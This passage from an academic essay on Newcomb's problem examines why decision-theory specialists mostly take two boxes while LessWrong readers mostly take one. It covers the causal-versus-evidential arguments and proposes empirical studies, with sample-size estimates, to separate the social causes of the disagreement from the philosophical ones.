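Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because their opaque box was already empty when they chose. In his view, they missed out because the riches "were reserved for the irrational". Gibbard and Harper had similarly argued that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards the irrational choice, irrational people will do well.

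Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can always invent a dilemma that rewards a bad theory, such as one that favours people who follow "alphabetical decision theory". But we already know that choosing alphabetically is a bad method, because it gives bad advice in nearly every other dilemma. Nobody has established in the same way that one-boxing is irrational, since that is the question in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares add that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice she expects, so anyone can get the million by being someone who takes one box, for whatever reason.

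Greene agrees about the predictor. He thinks causal theorists should accept that rational people will end up worse off in this case, without softening the result by claiming that the predictor rewards irrationality. Joyce comes close to accepting this. In an imagined dialogue quoted in *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, his causal theorist admits that it would have been better for her to be the one-boxing type, but denies that this gives her any reason to take one box now. Joyce says people feel torn because an act's value as news favors one choice and its value as a means favors the other. This explains how a two-boxer can consistently envy one-boxers. But an evidentialist can accept all of this and still ask why an act's value as a means should take priority.

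Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, follows the dispute a few steps further in a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Their predictor is 90% reliable. Erica suggests comparing what each of them would earn on average if they made the same choice many times. Chloe objects that Erica would find the million in front of her far more often, so the comparison would be unfair. The sums show what each has in mind:

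| | Erica's long run (million there 90% of the time) | Chloe's long run (million there 10% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Taking both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica and Chloe agree about every number in the table but disagree about which two to compare. Erica compares her $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe compares the two figures within a column and finds that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more in either long run.

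Chloe's rule makes both choices irrational in another game, where the predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors she expects the contestant to avoid, and is right 80% of the time. Someone who always picks the black door will average $20, but the white door would have averaged $80 over the same games. The reverse is true of someone who always picks the white door. Gallow has Chloe revise the rule until she concludes that rational people are the ones who create the most wealth in the long run, not the ones who end up with the most.

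Ahmed tries to answer the complaint about fairness on behalf of the evidentialists. He accepts that we should compare people who had the same opportunities, but he defines an opportunity by the agent's evidence. Roughly, an outcome counts as an opportunity if her confidence in it depends on what she intends to do. By this definition, everyone who faces a reliable but imperfect predictor has the same opportunities, and one-boxers make better use of them. Spencer objects that the definition would let us improve people's opportunities by deluding them. If we persuaded poor people that hard work would make them rich, they would gain an opportunity in Ahmed's sense even if none of them could ever become rich. Like Ahmed, Spencer defines opportunity in the terms of his own side's theory, and he thinks a person choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 plainly has better opportunities than one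 choosing between nothing and $1,000.

### The standoff

Lewis had hoped both sides could agree that a predictor can make irrational people rich. To test this, he imagined a predictor who leaves a million dollars only for people she expects to make the choice that EDT calls irrational.

The predictor can't carry out this policy if people know about it and trust her predictions. If one-boxing is irrational according to EDT, she will leave the million for one-boxers. Taking one box is then excellent evidence that the million is there, so EDT recommends taking one box. If two-boxing is irrational according to EDT, she will leave the million for two-boxers, so EDT recommends taking both. The only other possibility is that EDT ranks the two choices equally. Then neither choice is irrational and she never leaves the million. But if she never leaves it, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, so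 EDT doesn't rank the choices equally.

A causal theorist can consistently say that the predictor has reserved the riches for irrational people, but an evidentialist can't say this of any predictor whose policy is known, because announcing a large enough reward for a choice makes that choice rational under EDT. Lewis called the debate a standoff because neither side has to change its view of the one-boxers' wealth.

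Horgan, who defended one-boxing, reached a similar conclusion. *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (Horgan 1981) bases that defence on a different reading of counterfactuals. When we ask what would happen if you took both boxes, we usually hold the past fixed, so the contents of the opaque box stay as they are. But we can also hold the predictor's accuracy fixed and let the past vary. On this "backtracking" reading, if you took both boxes, the million would never have been there. Lewis recognised both readings but found only the ordinary one persuasive. Horgan later called the debate a stalemate because neither side could show that its reading was the right one for making decisions without assuming its own conclusion.

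Other cases have not broken the stalemate, because each theory does badly in some of them. Spencer describes one in which CDT does badly. An agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to take one box, she put $100 in the other. If she expected the agent to take the envelope, she tossed a coin to decide which box would hold the money. An agent who thinks each box equally likely to hold the $100 values each at $50, so CDT permits taking either box but not the envelope. People who take a box nearly always get nothing. The complaint about unequal opportunities doesn't help CDT here, because everyone has the same opportunities on both definitions.

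Weatherson turns the argument from riches against EDT. In his game, a fair coin lands heads or tails, and only the player sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has accurately predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and she says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, and she says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
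| Tails, and she says "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, and she says "Down" | 0 | 44 |

Any sensible player says "Up" after heads. After tails, an evidentialist expects 44 from "Down", because the demon will have predicted it and will guess correctly. If she says "Up", the demon will have predicted that too, so he will have learned nothing from her announcement and will guess at random. She then expects 34, the average of 40 and 28, so she says "Down". But this strategy always reveals how the coin landed, so she never wins the 400. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A player who follows a version of CDT that Gallow defends says "Up" whether the coin lands heads or tails. The demon has to guess at random, and she averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

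If the 400 payoff were any positive number below 60, the evidentialist would do better. But that payoff is available only after heads, when both players say "Up", and has no bearing on the choice they disagree about. Weatherson infers that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from riches. He doesn't take a side between EDT and CDT here, and he leaves open whether people who judge a whole decision theory by its results may use the argument.

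These cases give the strongest support to the purely philosophical explanation. Every available theory has some consequence that is hard to accept, and there is no neutral rule for weighing these consequences against each other. Reasonable people could weigh them differently even without any contact with decision theorists.

### Choosing an act or choosing a theory

The two sides may be stuck because they are testing different things. Greene compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist, who varies a treatment and observes its effect on the disease. In a thought experiment, the decision theorist varies something about the agents and observes how well off they become. If she varies only their acts and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. If she varies the theory they adopt before the prediction, those with a one-boxing theory tend to get $1 million and the others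 tend to get $1,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so one can favour one-boxing and still hold that rational choice is about causes.

Greene prefers the second experiment. He finds it odd to count a person's rationality as a hindrance comparable to false beliefs or bad luck. He calls theories that pass such tests "success-first" and thinks disputes about how to define expected utility are a distraction.

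His proposal explains why the communities baffle each other. Greene mentions that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius called people "insane" for taking one box when both boxes are transparent. Many people in fields related to AI would do that, and they seem insane only to someone who assumes we must be testing acts. A programmer deciding what to build into a machine has an obvious reason to test the theory instead.

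But the two questions don't divide the camps neatly, because causal theorists mostly agree with one-boxers about which disposition is best. Joyce admits that it is better to be the one-boxing type. A causal theorist who expected to meet the predictor next week would pay to become a one-boxer today. The camps still disagree about whether the theory it was best to have adopted determines which act is rational now.

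The philosopher David Gauthier thought that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it, and Derek Parfit argued against him. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a LessWrong post about their disagreement, gives the example of a demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. You would be better off becoming irrational, but the foolish things you did afterwards would not necessarily be rational. Greene excludes such cases from his tests because the demon punishes people for how they think, not for what they choose. If someone poisoned every patient who took a flu treatment, we would not conclude that the treatment was ineffective. Greene's rule does not exclude Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds only to the choice it expects.

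Greene acknowledges an awkward limit to his approach. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's choice of theory could not have influenced it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's own rationality. His causal argument for one-boxing therefore depends on when the prediction was made, while EDT's recommendation does not.

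Transparent boxes offer a way to find out which question a one-boxer is answering. Suppose that she can see the million before she chooses:

| Theory | Opaque box | Transparent boxes, million visible |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both | Take both |
| EDT | Take one | Take both |
| FDT and success-first theories | Take one | Take one |

An evidentialist who can see the million also takes the extra $1,000, while someone who acts on the best disposition to have had leaves the $1,000 behind. Academic evidentialists are therefore answering the same question as causal theorists, which is what to do once the boxes are full, and not just the engineer's question of which disposition to build into an agent. In the standard problem, where the agent can't see whether the million is there, they give the opposite answer.

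*The philosopher's paradox* lists quite a few academic one-boxers: Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit, Michael Dummett, Horgan, Horwich, Price, Spohn and Thomas Vinci. Some of them have unusual reasons, such as Spohn's argument about commitments, but *Two-boxing is irrational* is clearly about the act itself. It argues that once you have come to think you will take both boxes, you expect to leave with only $1,000, so your aim in taking them can't be to get rich. It can only be to get more than you would by taking one box, and the article denies that this is an intelligible aim on its own. A causal theorist will reply that wanting an extra $1,000 is intelligible. Both are talking about the same choice at the same moment.

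LessWrong and the specialists may therefore disagree partly because they are answering different questions, but this can't explain the split among the specialists. We would also still need an explanation from outside philosophy for why one community took up the question about programs and the other the question about acts.

### Economists and game theorists

Economists are a useful comparison because they know the mathematics of choice well but usually learn it from a different starting point. Many use Savage's framework, in which the probabilities of states are the same for every act. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that Jeffrey's theory treats acts as propositions with probabilities of their own, so an act can be evidence about a state. Titelbaum's draft textbook chapter, *Decision Theory*, presents this as an improvement on Savage because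 it extends the theory to acts and states that are not independent.

Evidentialists take one box because the choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box. Someone who knows only Savage's framework has trouble stating this reason. We might therefore expect economists trained in that framework to take two boxes, or to dismiss the problem as badly posed. If they did, we could not tell whether an argument had persuaded them or whether they had not been taught the opposing one.

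Game theory textbooks also follow dominance in the prisoner's dilemma and recommend defecting. Neal argues that this is correct on the usual assumptions, and that by the same reasoning a self-interested person should not vote in a large election. He adds that those assumptions leave out most people's real motives for cooperating and voting.

A game theorist's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on who moves first. Suppose that the predictor wants only to be right. If she makes her forecast first and keeps it secret, two-boxing dominates. The predictor can work this out, so she leaves the opaque box empty and the player gets $1,000. If the player can openly commit to a choice before the forecast, she commits to one box and gets the million. Game theorists who imagine different games will therefore give different answers, even if they agree about game theory.

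The few published treatments don't all favour two boxes. Bar-Hillel and Margalit used game theory in 1972 to argue for taking one box. According to Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, they held that dominance loses its appeal when the agent's actions affect the state of the world, and treated the predictor as a player who tries to be right as often as possible. Weber objects that they took the predictor's accuracy as given. In a game, that accuracy should follow from the players' choices, so their assumption generally conflicts with the equilibrium they propose.

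The economist Thomas Schelling also fits poorly with the idea that economists will side with dominance. Greene treats him as a forerunner of the success-first approach. In one of Schelling's examples, two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, and people who chose at random would match half the time. But a large majority say heads, so they do much better than chance. Schelling concluded that the best rule people can find is a rational rule, whatever its rationale. Greene applies the same standard to Newcomb's problem and takes one box.

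Robert Grafstein also applies the problem to social science, and Spencer reads him as thinking that the world is full of Newcomb-style problems. There is little other evidence. Nobody seems to have polled economists, and the handful of people who chose to write about the problem can't represent the profession. If most economists took two boxes for the same reasons as philosophers, that would be some evidence that the arguments persuade people outside one small academic community, provided we could account for the effect of Savage's framework.

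### The same arguments, opposite majorities

If arguments alone explained people's answers, well-informed groups would divide in similar ways. They would all converge on one answer if it had the better arguments, and each would split in about the same proportion if the arguments were balanced.

Specialists are much more likely than LessWrong readers to choose two boxes. Of the 45 or so specialists who chose a side in 2020, 35 were two-boxers. If they had divided as LessWrong respondents did in 2013, we would expect about five.

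Defenders of the purely philosophical explanation can object that most LessWrong readers are not well informed by academic standards. This is fair, and their lack of expertise probably accounts for some of the gap. But the people on the site who know the subject best, such as those who developed its decision theories, have read the leading causal theorists and still take one box.

Another defence is that the two groups have heard different arguments. LessWrong readers think about programs that predict each other, while philosophy students spend more time on causation and counterfactuals. This is plausible, but which arguments a person has heard depends on where she studied and what her friends read, so the explanation is already partly sociological.

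Neal's work suggests a third defence, that the groups imagine different predictors. He blames 57 years without consensus on a failure to describe the problem concretely. He would take both boxes with any predictor who could exist today, but he argues that a nearly perfect one would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, so her choice may cause the million to be there. If she thinks the two are equally likely and would care about the real person's winnings if she were the simulation, taking one box gains $500,000 in expectation and costs about $500. CDT then recommends taking one box.

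The two communities imagine different predictors, but this can explain at most part of their disagreement. Yudkowsky's predictor is a superintelligence and Joyce's is a psychologist, so a causal theorist who accepts Neal's analysis could agree with both communities about the cases they have in mind. However, Yudkowsky and Soares use FDT to recommend one box even when the predictor errs 1% of the time, without supposing that the agent might be a simulation. Causal theorists such as Lewis take two boxes even when the predictor is very accurate.

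Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, blames the lack of agreement on inconsistent notation and on theorists who call one theory better than another without defining good performance. He quotes Joyce, as well as Levinstein and Soares, saying that a theory gets Newcomb's problem right without a formal measure to support the claim. His own measure is how a population would fare if everyone in it had to follow a given theory. This would make comparisons more precise, but causal theorists could reject it, as they reject Greene's, because it tests theories and not acts. Vagueness of this kind would hamper both communities, so it can help explain why the debate has lasted so long, but not why one group favours taking two boxes and the other favours taking one.

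The standoff is a problem for the purely philosophical explanation. If Lewis and Horgan are right, each side can answer the other consistently and neither can persuade a determined opponent. Such arguments would tend not to change people's minds, so groups that started with similar intuitions should have stayed similar unless something else changed their views or different people joined. A defender of the purely philosophical explanation could reply that there is no standoff because one side has won, but would then have to explain why so many informed people in the other community haven't noticed.

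The arguments seem to produce agreement in some cases. Causal theorists and defenders of FDT both say that one may smoke in the lesion case, and Greene's experiments support them. Neither a person's act nor her decision theory affects the lesion, so the two ways of testing give the same answer. In Newcomb's problem they give different answers, and the communities disagree. Group loyalty alone would not predict this pattern. But Yudkowsky wanted a theory that permitted smoking before he had one, so the agreement may come more from a shared intuition than from any argument.

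## What studies could separate social causes from philosophical ones?

A specialist who followed the dominance argument and one who copied her supervisor will both answer "two boxes" in a survey. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary one influence while holding the other fixed, for example by giving people the same argument from different sources. They could also follow people over time, or compare students who got different teachers by chance. Nobody seems to have run such a study on Newcomb's problem, but researchers have used some of these methods on comparable questions.

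### Too few specialists

Specialists in decision theory are the people whose views most need explaining, but there are few of them. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, only 48 answered the question about Newcomb's problem, and 73% of them took two boxes. Suppose an experimenter gives half of a group of specialists some treatment, such as a new argument for one-boxing, and leaves the other half alone. The table shows how many specialists she needs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

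| Two-boxers without the treatment | Two-boxers with it | People needed in each half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 63% | 338 | 676 |
| 73% | 53% | 88 | 176 |
| 73% | 43% | 39 | 78 |

To detect a 10-point change in the rate of two-boxing, a researcher would need 14 times as many specialists as the 48 who answered the survey. If all 48 took part, she could reliably detect only a treatment that cut two-boxing to about 36%, half its usual level.

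Philosophers in general are easier to recruit. For his second study of reflection and philosophical views, Byrd calculated that he needed 782 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. He recruited 745 respondents through two philosophy blogs and a mailing list, and another 225 through Amazon Mechanical Turk. He excluded 265 for incomplete or insincere answers, which left 705, of whom about 280 had or were working towards a doctorate in philosophy. An experiment on a few hundred philosophers is therefore realistic, but most of them would not be decision theorists.

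### Following students from before their first course

The most direct way to separate training from selection is to survey the same students before they study any decision theory, after the course, at the end of the degree and during any doctorate. Researchers would record each student's choice, confidence and reasons every time, and ask in the first survey whether she had already heard of the problem. Students from another subject would serve as a comparison group.

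If training changes minds, one-boxers who take the course should switch more often than similar students who don't. If selection is the main cause, few people should switch, but two-boxers should be more likely than one-boxers to continue with the subject. The study would also show whether the specialists' majority comes mainly from students who began with no opinion.

A study of a single course would be manageable. If 20% of students switched to two boxes and 10% switched the other way, researchers would need about 230 students who had an opinion both before and after the course to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Warsaw study of philosophical intuitions had 226 students, including its comparison group.

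Measuring selection would take far more people, because so few students become specialists. If selection were the only cause of the 2009 figures, two-boxers would be 2.7 times as likely as one-boxers to specialize. If 1% of one-boxers and 2.7% of two-boxers did so, researchers would need about 980 students in each group to detect the difference. Only about a third of undergraduates choose a side, so researchers would have to start with about 5,700 students and wait a decade or more. If the rates were ten times lower, which is probably more realistic, they would have to start with about 58,000. They could save time by recording who takes a second course in decision theory, or by starting with new doctoral students, though some selection would already have happened by then.

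The first questionnaire could change the results. A student who sees Newcomb's problem in September may look it up and read several arguments by October. To check for this, researchers could question a random half of the class only at the end. They would also have to keep the wording the same throughout, since lay people's answers seem to depend heavily on how the problem is presented.

### Teachers assigned by chance

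Students who choose a two-boxing teacher may have agreed with her already. In a large introductory course, however, the timetable often determines which class a student joins. Researchers could ask the instructors for their answers to Newcomb's problem, then compare the answers of their students before and after the course. If the classes were alike at the start and differed afterwards, the instructors probably caused the difference.

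This would show that teachers matter, but not why. A two-boxer may explain the dominance argument better than a one-boxer does. Researchers could remove that difference by showing every class the same recorded lecture, and then telling a random half of the students in each class what their instructor thinks. If only the students who were told moved towards their instructor's answer, that would be evidence of deference.

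Students in the same class tend to resemble one another, so each additional student provides less information than one in a random sample would. In a study of 20 classes of 25 students, with 5% of the variation in answers lying between classes, the 500 students would provide about as much information for comparing instructors as 227 independent students. If half the instructors were one-boxers, researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 19 percentage points or more between the two sets of classes.

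With only twenty instructors, other differences between them could also affect the results. The one-boxers might be younger, or more popular. Students might also write what they think their instructor wants to read, even in an anonymous survey. A follow-up a year later would help, because students would have less reason to please a former teacher.

### How long can copying sustain a majority?

The earlier calculation, in which a majority faded although most students deferred to a teacher, is a special case of a simple model. Let *x* be the share of two-boxers among today's specialists. A share *a* of new specialists copies an adviser, and the rest take two boxes at a base rate *p*, whatever their teachers think. The share in the next generation is then

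*ax* + (1 − *a*)*p*.

Suppose that 70% of current specialists take two boxes, that 80% of new specialists copy their advisers, and that the rest take two boxes at the base rate of 47%, as among the undergraduates of 2009. The share of two-boxers in the next generation is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 47%, or about 65%. In the following two generations it falls to about 62% and 59%. The gap between this share and the base rate shrinks by a fifth each generation, so it halves about every three generations.

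Copying alone therefore cannot sustain a majority above the base rate. But if an academic generation lasts 20 years, the lead would take about 60 years to halve, which is longer than philosophers have been publishing on the problem. An early majority could therefore still be visible today even if only copying had preserved it. It is harder to explain with this model how two-boxers reached 70%, since Nozick's friends and students divided almost evenly.

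Two-boxers may remain the majority because they train more students. In this model, the majority stays at 70% indefinitely if each two-boxing adviser has about a third more students than each one-boxing adviser. Two-boxers could have more students even if neither side had better arguments, for instance if the early two-boxers got jobs in departments with large doctoral programmes. Researchers could check by counting each adviser's students in dissertation records.

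Chance also matters in a field this small. If the next generation has 48 specialists and each has a 65% chance of taking two boxes, there is about a one-in-four chance that at least 70% of them will do so. This share varies more when students have advisers in common. With 12 advisers training four students each, its standard deviation rises from about 7 percentage points to about 11. A majority could grow for a generation by chance, and researchers might then look for a cause that does not exist.

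The model can also be used to measure copying. If 80% of students copy their teachers, about 89% of two-boxers' students should take two boxes, compared with 9% of one-boxers' students. The gap of 80 points equals *a*, the share who copy. Even with 48 specialists, 34 of them trained by two-boxers, the margin of error would be about 19 points, so copying on this scale would be obvious. If only 20% copied, the expected gap would be 20 points and the margin about 30, so the study could easily miss it.

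Agreement between students and advisers would not prove that the students copied their advisers, however. Researchers would also need to know what the students thought before they chose an adviser and what happened to those who disagreed, as they would for the students of CDT's founders.

### The same argument under different names

Economists have already tested how much an author's name affects reviewers' judgments. In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a paper by two authors, one prominent and one little known. Because both had written it, the experimenters could show either name alone without inventing an author. Of the reviewers who saw only the prominent name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known name. About 100 people reviewed each version, so the 42-point gap between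 the two names has a margin of error of about 12 points. More people agreed to review the paper when they saw the prominent name, so the groups may have differed slightly, but this is unlikely to explain the gap.

A second experiment is more relevant to Newcomb's problem because it measured agreement with claims, which is closer to accepting a theory than recommending publication is. Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to evaluate statements by prominent economists. They randomly attributed each statement to a mainstream source, a less mainstream one or nobody. Economists agreed significantly less when the source was less mainstream or missing, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (2019).

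A respected name can be a good reason to take a claim more seriously, especially for someone who cannot check the claim, so we would expect specialists to rely on names less in their own area. But Javdani and Chang found that a claim's source affected experts and non-experts similarly. The source also affected economists very differently depending on their political views, and it had no effect on their confidence in their evaluations. They conclude that the pattern fits bias better than a neutral use of the source as evidence.

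In a similar study of Newcomb's problem, researchers could divide people into four groups. The first would read only the problem. The second would also read an anonymous argument for taking two boxes, the third would learn that a famous decision theorist takes two boxes but not why, and the fourth would get both the argument and the name. Comparing the second and third groups with the first would show the effects of the argument and of authority. Comparing the fourth with the second would show whether a name makes the argument more persuasive. To apply the rule of symmetry, researchers would do the same for one-boxing with another four groups.

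The best participants would be philosophers who do not know the problem, because they are used to judging arguments but have no position to defend. Many of the 714 people excluded from the headline figures for 2020 are probably like this. If half of the first group took two boxes, researchers would need about 90 people per group to detect a rise to 70%, or 360 for the four groups. To detect a rise to 60%, they would need 385 per group, or 1,540 in total, which is more than twice the number excluded.

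Participants could also read arguments for both sides in random order. If they tended to favor the side they read first, and the effect lasted, the way people first learned of the problem could help explain why philosophers and LessWrong readers disagree.

However, a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for years in a field. The effect of a name might fade once people had time to think, or grow if they kept hearing the same opinion from colleagues. Specialists would also recognize most of the published arguments, but Huber and colleagues' method could still work with a new paper co-written by an academic philosopher and a member of the rationalist community. Each reviewer would see only one of the two names, which would test whether philosophers discount work by outsiders.

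### Asking each community the other's question

Researchers could test whether the two communities are answering different questions by randomly assigning members of each to answer one of two questions: which act is rational once the boxes are full, or what they would program a machine to do. The programming question would have to specify that the predictor examines the program before filling the boxes.

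If the communities disagree only because they are answering different questions, most of the disagreement should disappear when both are asked the same one. If they hold different theories, they should still disagree about which act to choose but agree about which program to write, since CDT also recommends writing a program that takes one box.

The small number of specialists is less of a problem here. If nearly all of them favoured a one-boxing program, two-boxing would fall from about three-quarters to almost nothing, and 24 people in each half would be enough to show it. On LessWrong, where about 90% took one box in 2013, researchers would need about 200 readers for each question to detect a 10-point fall. That year, 1,155 respondents chose either one box or two.

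But both communities know the standard answers to these questions, and people may recognize what the researchers are testing. A participant who wants to support her side could give its usual verdict without thinking about the wording, so the study should include unfamiliar stories with the same structure, such as Naito and Shirado's example of a company that predicts whether an applicant will interview elsewhere. If people switch sides on a new story, they may have learned an answer to Newcomb's problem without adopting the theory behind it. They may also be responding to details of that story, so researchers would need several.

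### Coding the reasons people give

Researchers could also ask people to explain their answers and then classify the explanations. Nozick did this informally with the letters to *Scientific American*. In a more careful study, two people would classify each explanation independently, without knowing which community it came from. One should be a one-boxer and the other a two-boxer, since each might be too quick to call the other side's reasoning confused. With about 100 people from each community, researchers could estimate how common each reason is in each community to within 10 percentage points.

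If arguments explain the disagreement, people should give reasons that fit their theory and apply the same reasons to other cases. The version with transparent boxes is especially useful for telling one-boxers apart, because evidential theorists should switch to two boxes there and defenders of FDT should not. Researchers could use it to estimate how many one-boxers, like most of those in Schwarz's class, do not reason as evidential theorists. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* asks people which choice they would prefer to learn they had made, and this question serves a similar purpose for lay two-boxers.

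Bensinger used the 2020 survey to check a proposed explanation, that the communities disagree because LessWrong readers identify with their algorithm and academic decision theorists with their physical body. But 67% of the decision theorists at comparable departments accepted a psychological view of personal identity, compared with 44% of philosophers at those departments. Bensinger infers that either the explanation is wrong or decision theorists have not followed their view of identity to its conclusion. Only 18 decision theorists answered, so the margin of error is about 22 points, and "psychological" does not mean quite the same as "algorithmic". A better study would ask the same people about personal identity and Newcomb's problem, and test whether those who identify with their algorithm take one box more often.

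The reasons people give may not be what caused their choice. Someone who picked up two-boxing from her colleagues could later learn the dominance argument and sincerely cite it. Researchers could test a stated reason by asking about a case where it doesn't apply. If a person says she takes two boxes because the predictor might be wrong, they can ask what she would do if the predictor were infallible. If she still takes two boxes, the possibility of error cannot be her only reason. This test works less well for specialists, who have usually prepared several reasons for the same choice.

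### Models of scientific networks

Philosophers of science also use computer simulations to study how views spread. Kevin Zollman's "The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities" (2007) describes scientists choosing between two options, which we can think of as medical treatments. The old treatment works half the time and the new one works slightly more often, but the scientists do not know that the new one is better. In each round, every scientist uses the treatment she thinks is better and shares her results with the people she is connected to. They all then update their beliefs.

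Zollman found that communities in which everyone shares results decide faster, but settle on the worse treatment more often. A run of unlucky results can lead everyone to abandon the new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. In a community with fewer connections, some scientists do not hear about the bad results and keep trying the new treatment. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that the advantage of having fewer connections largely disappears when the better option is easier to identify.

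In "Scientific Polarization" (2018), O'Connor and James Weatherall changed the model so that scientists give less weight to evidence from people whose beliefs differ from their own. Once two groups' beliefs differ enough, they ignore each other's results, and each can stay confident in a different treatment indefinitely. In another of their models, scientists also prefer to act as their neighbours do. Groups whose members are closely connected can then settle on different actions, even when some members have evidence that the other action is better.

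The models fit Newcomb's problem poorly, although academic decision theorists and LessWrong readers may look like two such groups. In the models, each trial returns a payoff that is evidence about which option is better. Repeating Newcomb's problem would teach the two sides nothing about the point they dispute, because they already agree about the winnings and disagree only about which ones to compare, like the one-boxer and the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue. A modeller would have to settle that dispute before deciding what counts as a payoff in the simulation.

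Conformity and distrust can operate without payoffs, so those parts of the models might still apply. But without evidence from experiments, they show only that separate groups could settle on different answers, and they would work equally well with the answers reversed. A better model would have people exchange arguments instead of results. To make it realistic, researchers would first need to measure how persuasive the arguments are to people with no prior view, which the experiment with names and arguments could do.

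### What happens when a leading scientist dies?

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea on the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked to 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

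After a star died, the number of papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields. Papers by people who had never collaborated with the star rose by 8.6%, and after five years this increase offset the decline. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different earlier work. Their papers were also unusually influential, with the number in the top 1% by citations rising by about 38%.

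Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that star scientists had used control over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure. After a star's death, they were slower to enter subfields where the star's collaborators formed a close network or could limit access to funding and publication. However, earlier studies of scientific revolutions found little evidence that established scientists accept new theories more slowly than novices. Leading figures may have more influence in ordinary research, where no decisive discovery forces people to choose.

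Decision theory offers a small natural experiment of this kind. Lewis, Nozick and Jeffrey all died between October 2001 and November 2002. Researchers could count the articles for and against two-boxing published before and after these deaths, separating the work of the three men's former students and correspondents from everyone else's. But the effects of the deaths would be hard to distinguish from the effects of anything else that happened at the time, and the three did not all defend the same position. Azoulay and colleagues also suggest that fields where people work alone or in very small groups may change with less resistance, and most philosophers work that way.

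Counts of articles would not show whether anyone had changed their mind, either, because new one-boxers might have started writing while existing two-boxers kept their view. To find out, researchers would need to know what specialists thought before the deaths, but Bourget and Chalmers ran their first survey seven years after Jeffrey died.

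## Does a social explanation of a view count against it?

Someone who takes two boxes only because her supervisor does may still be right to take them. Inferring that a belief is true or false from facts about where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. Explaining why specialists accept the dominance argument makes it neither stronger nor weaker, and the same is true of the argument that one-boxing is rational because one-boxers end up richer.

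But the origin of a belief can be evidence about how well the believer has judged. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) gives the example of learning that you believe Portland is the capital of Maine because someone hypnotised you. The hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital, but you should still lose confidence, because the hypnotist could have made you believe the same of any other city. A social explanation may likewise show that people have less reason for confidence than they thought, and that outsiders should give less weight to their agreement.

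### Oxford or Harvard

In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because, as he recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction*, leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to separate *analytic* truths, which hold purely because of what words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), from *synthetic* truths, which depend on something more. In his second year he read an article by W. V. Quine, Harvard's leading philosopher, who denied that truths divide this way. Cohen worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were not good.

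Most philosophers of G. A. Cohen's generation who studied at Harvard reject the analytic/synthetic distinction, and Cohen could not believe this was an accident. He thought students at each university had found the local arguments especially impressive because they heard them in person from people they knew. In that sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, but going to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction sound.

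Cohen had studied both sides, so he had not blindly copied his teachers. The same may be true of a specialist who trained under a causal theorist and read the evidentialists carefully, or of a LessWrong reader who first met Joyce's arguments in Yudkowsky's essay. Perhaps each community hears a deeper case for its own view. Cohen accepts that this would explain how intelligent people come to disagree, but he doesn't think it helps any of them decide what to believe, because an Oxford student can be fairly sure that Harvard students heard an equally deep case against the analytic/synthetic distinction.

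He contrasts this with the belief that the earth is round. Someone who holds it might have believed the earth was flat if flat-earthers had raised her, but that need not trouble her, because her evidence is overwhelming. Many people on both sides of Newcomb's problem think their case is as strong as hers. Lewis and Horgan disagreed about the answer, but each concluded that the other side could defend its position consistently, so neither seems to have thought his own case was that strong.

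White argues in *You just believe that because* that Cohen's worry is really about disagreement. As Vavova describes his argument, Cohen should be troubled because intelligent people who know the same arguments reject his conclusion, and the story about universities gives him no further reason to worry. White tests this with a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to think that any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but thinks the best explanations of why, for example that clever professors can make a compelling case for a false view, are ultimately about disagreement. If he is right, research into the causes of two-boxing can do little to undermine it, because a specialist who knows that the LessWrong community disagrees with her already has the evidence that matters.

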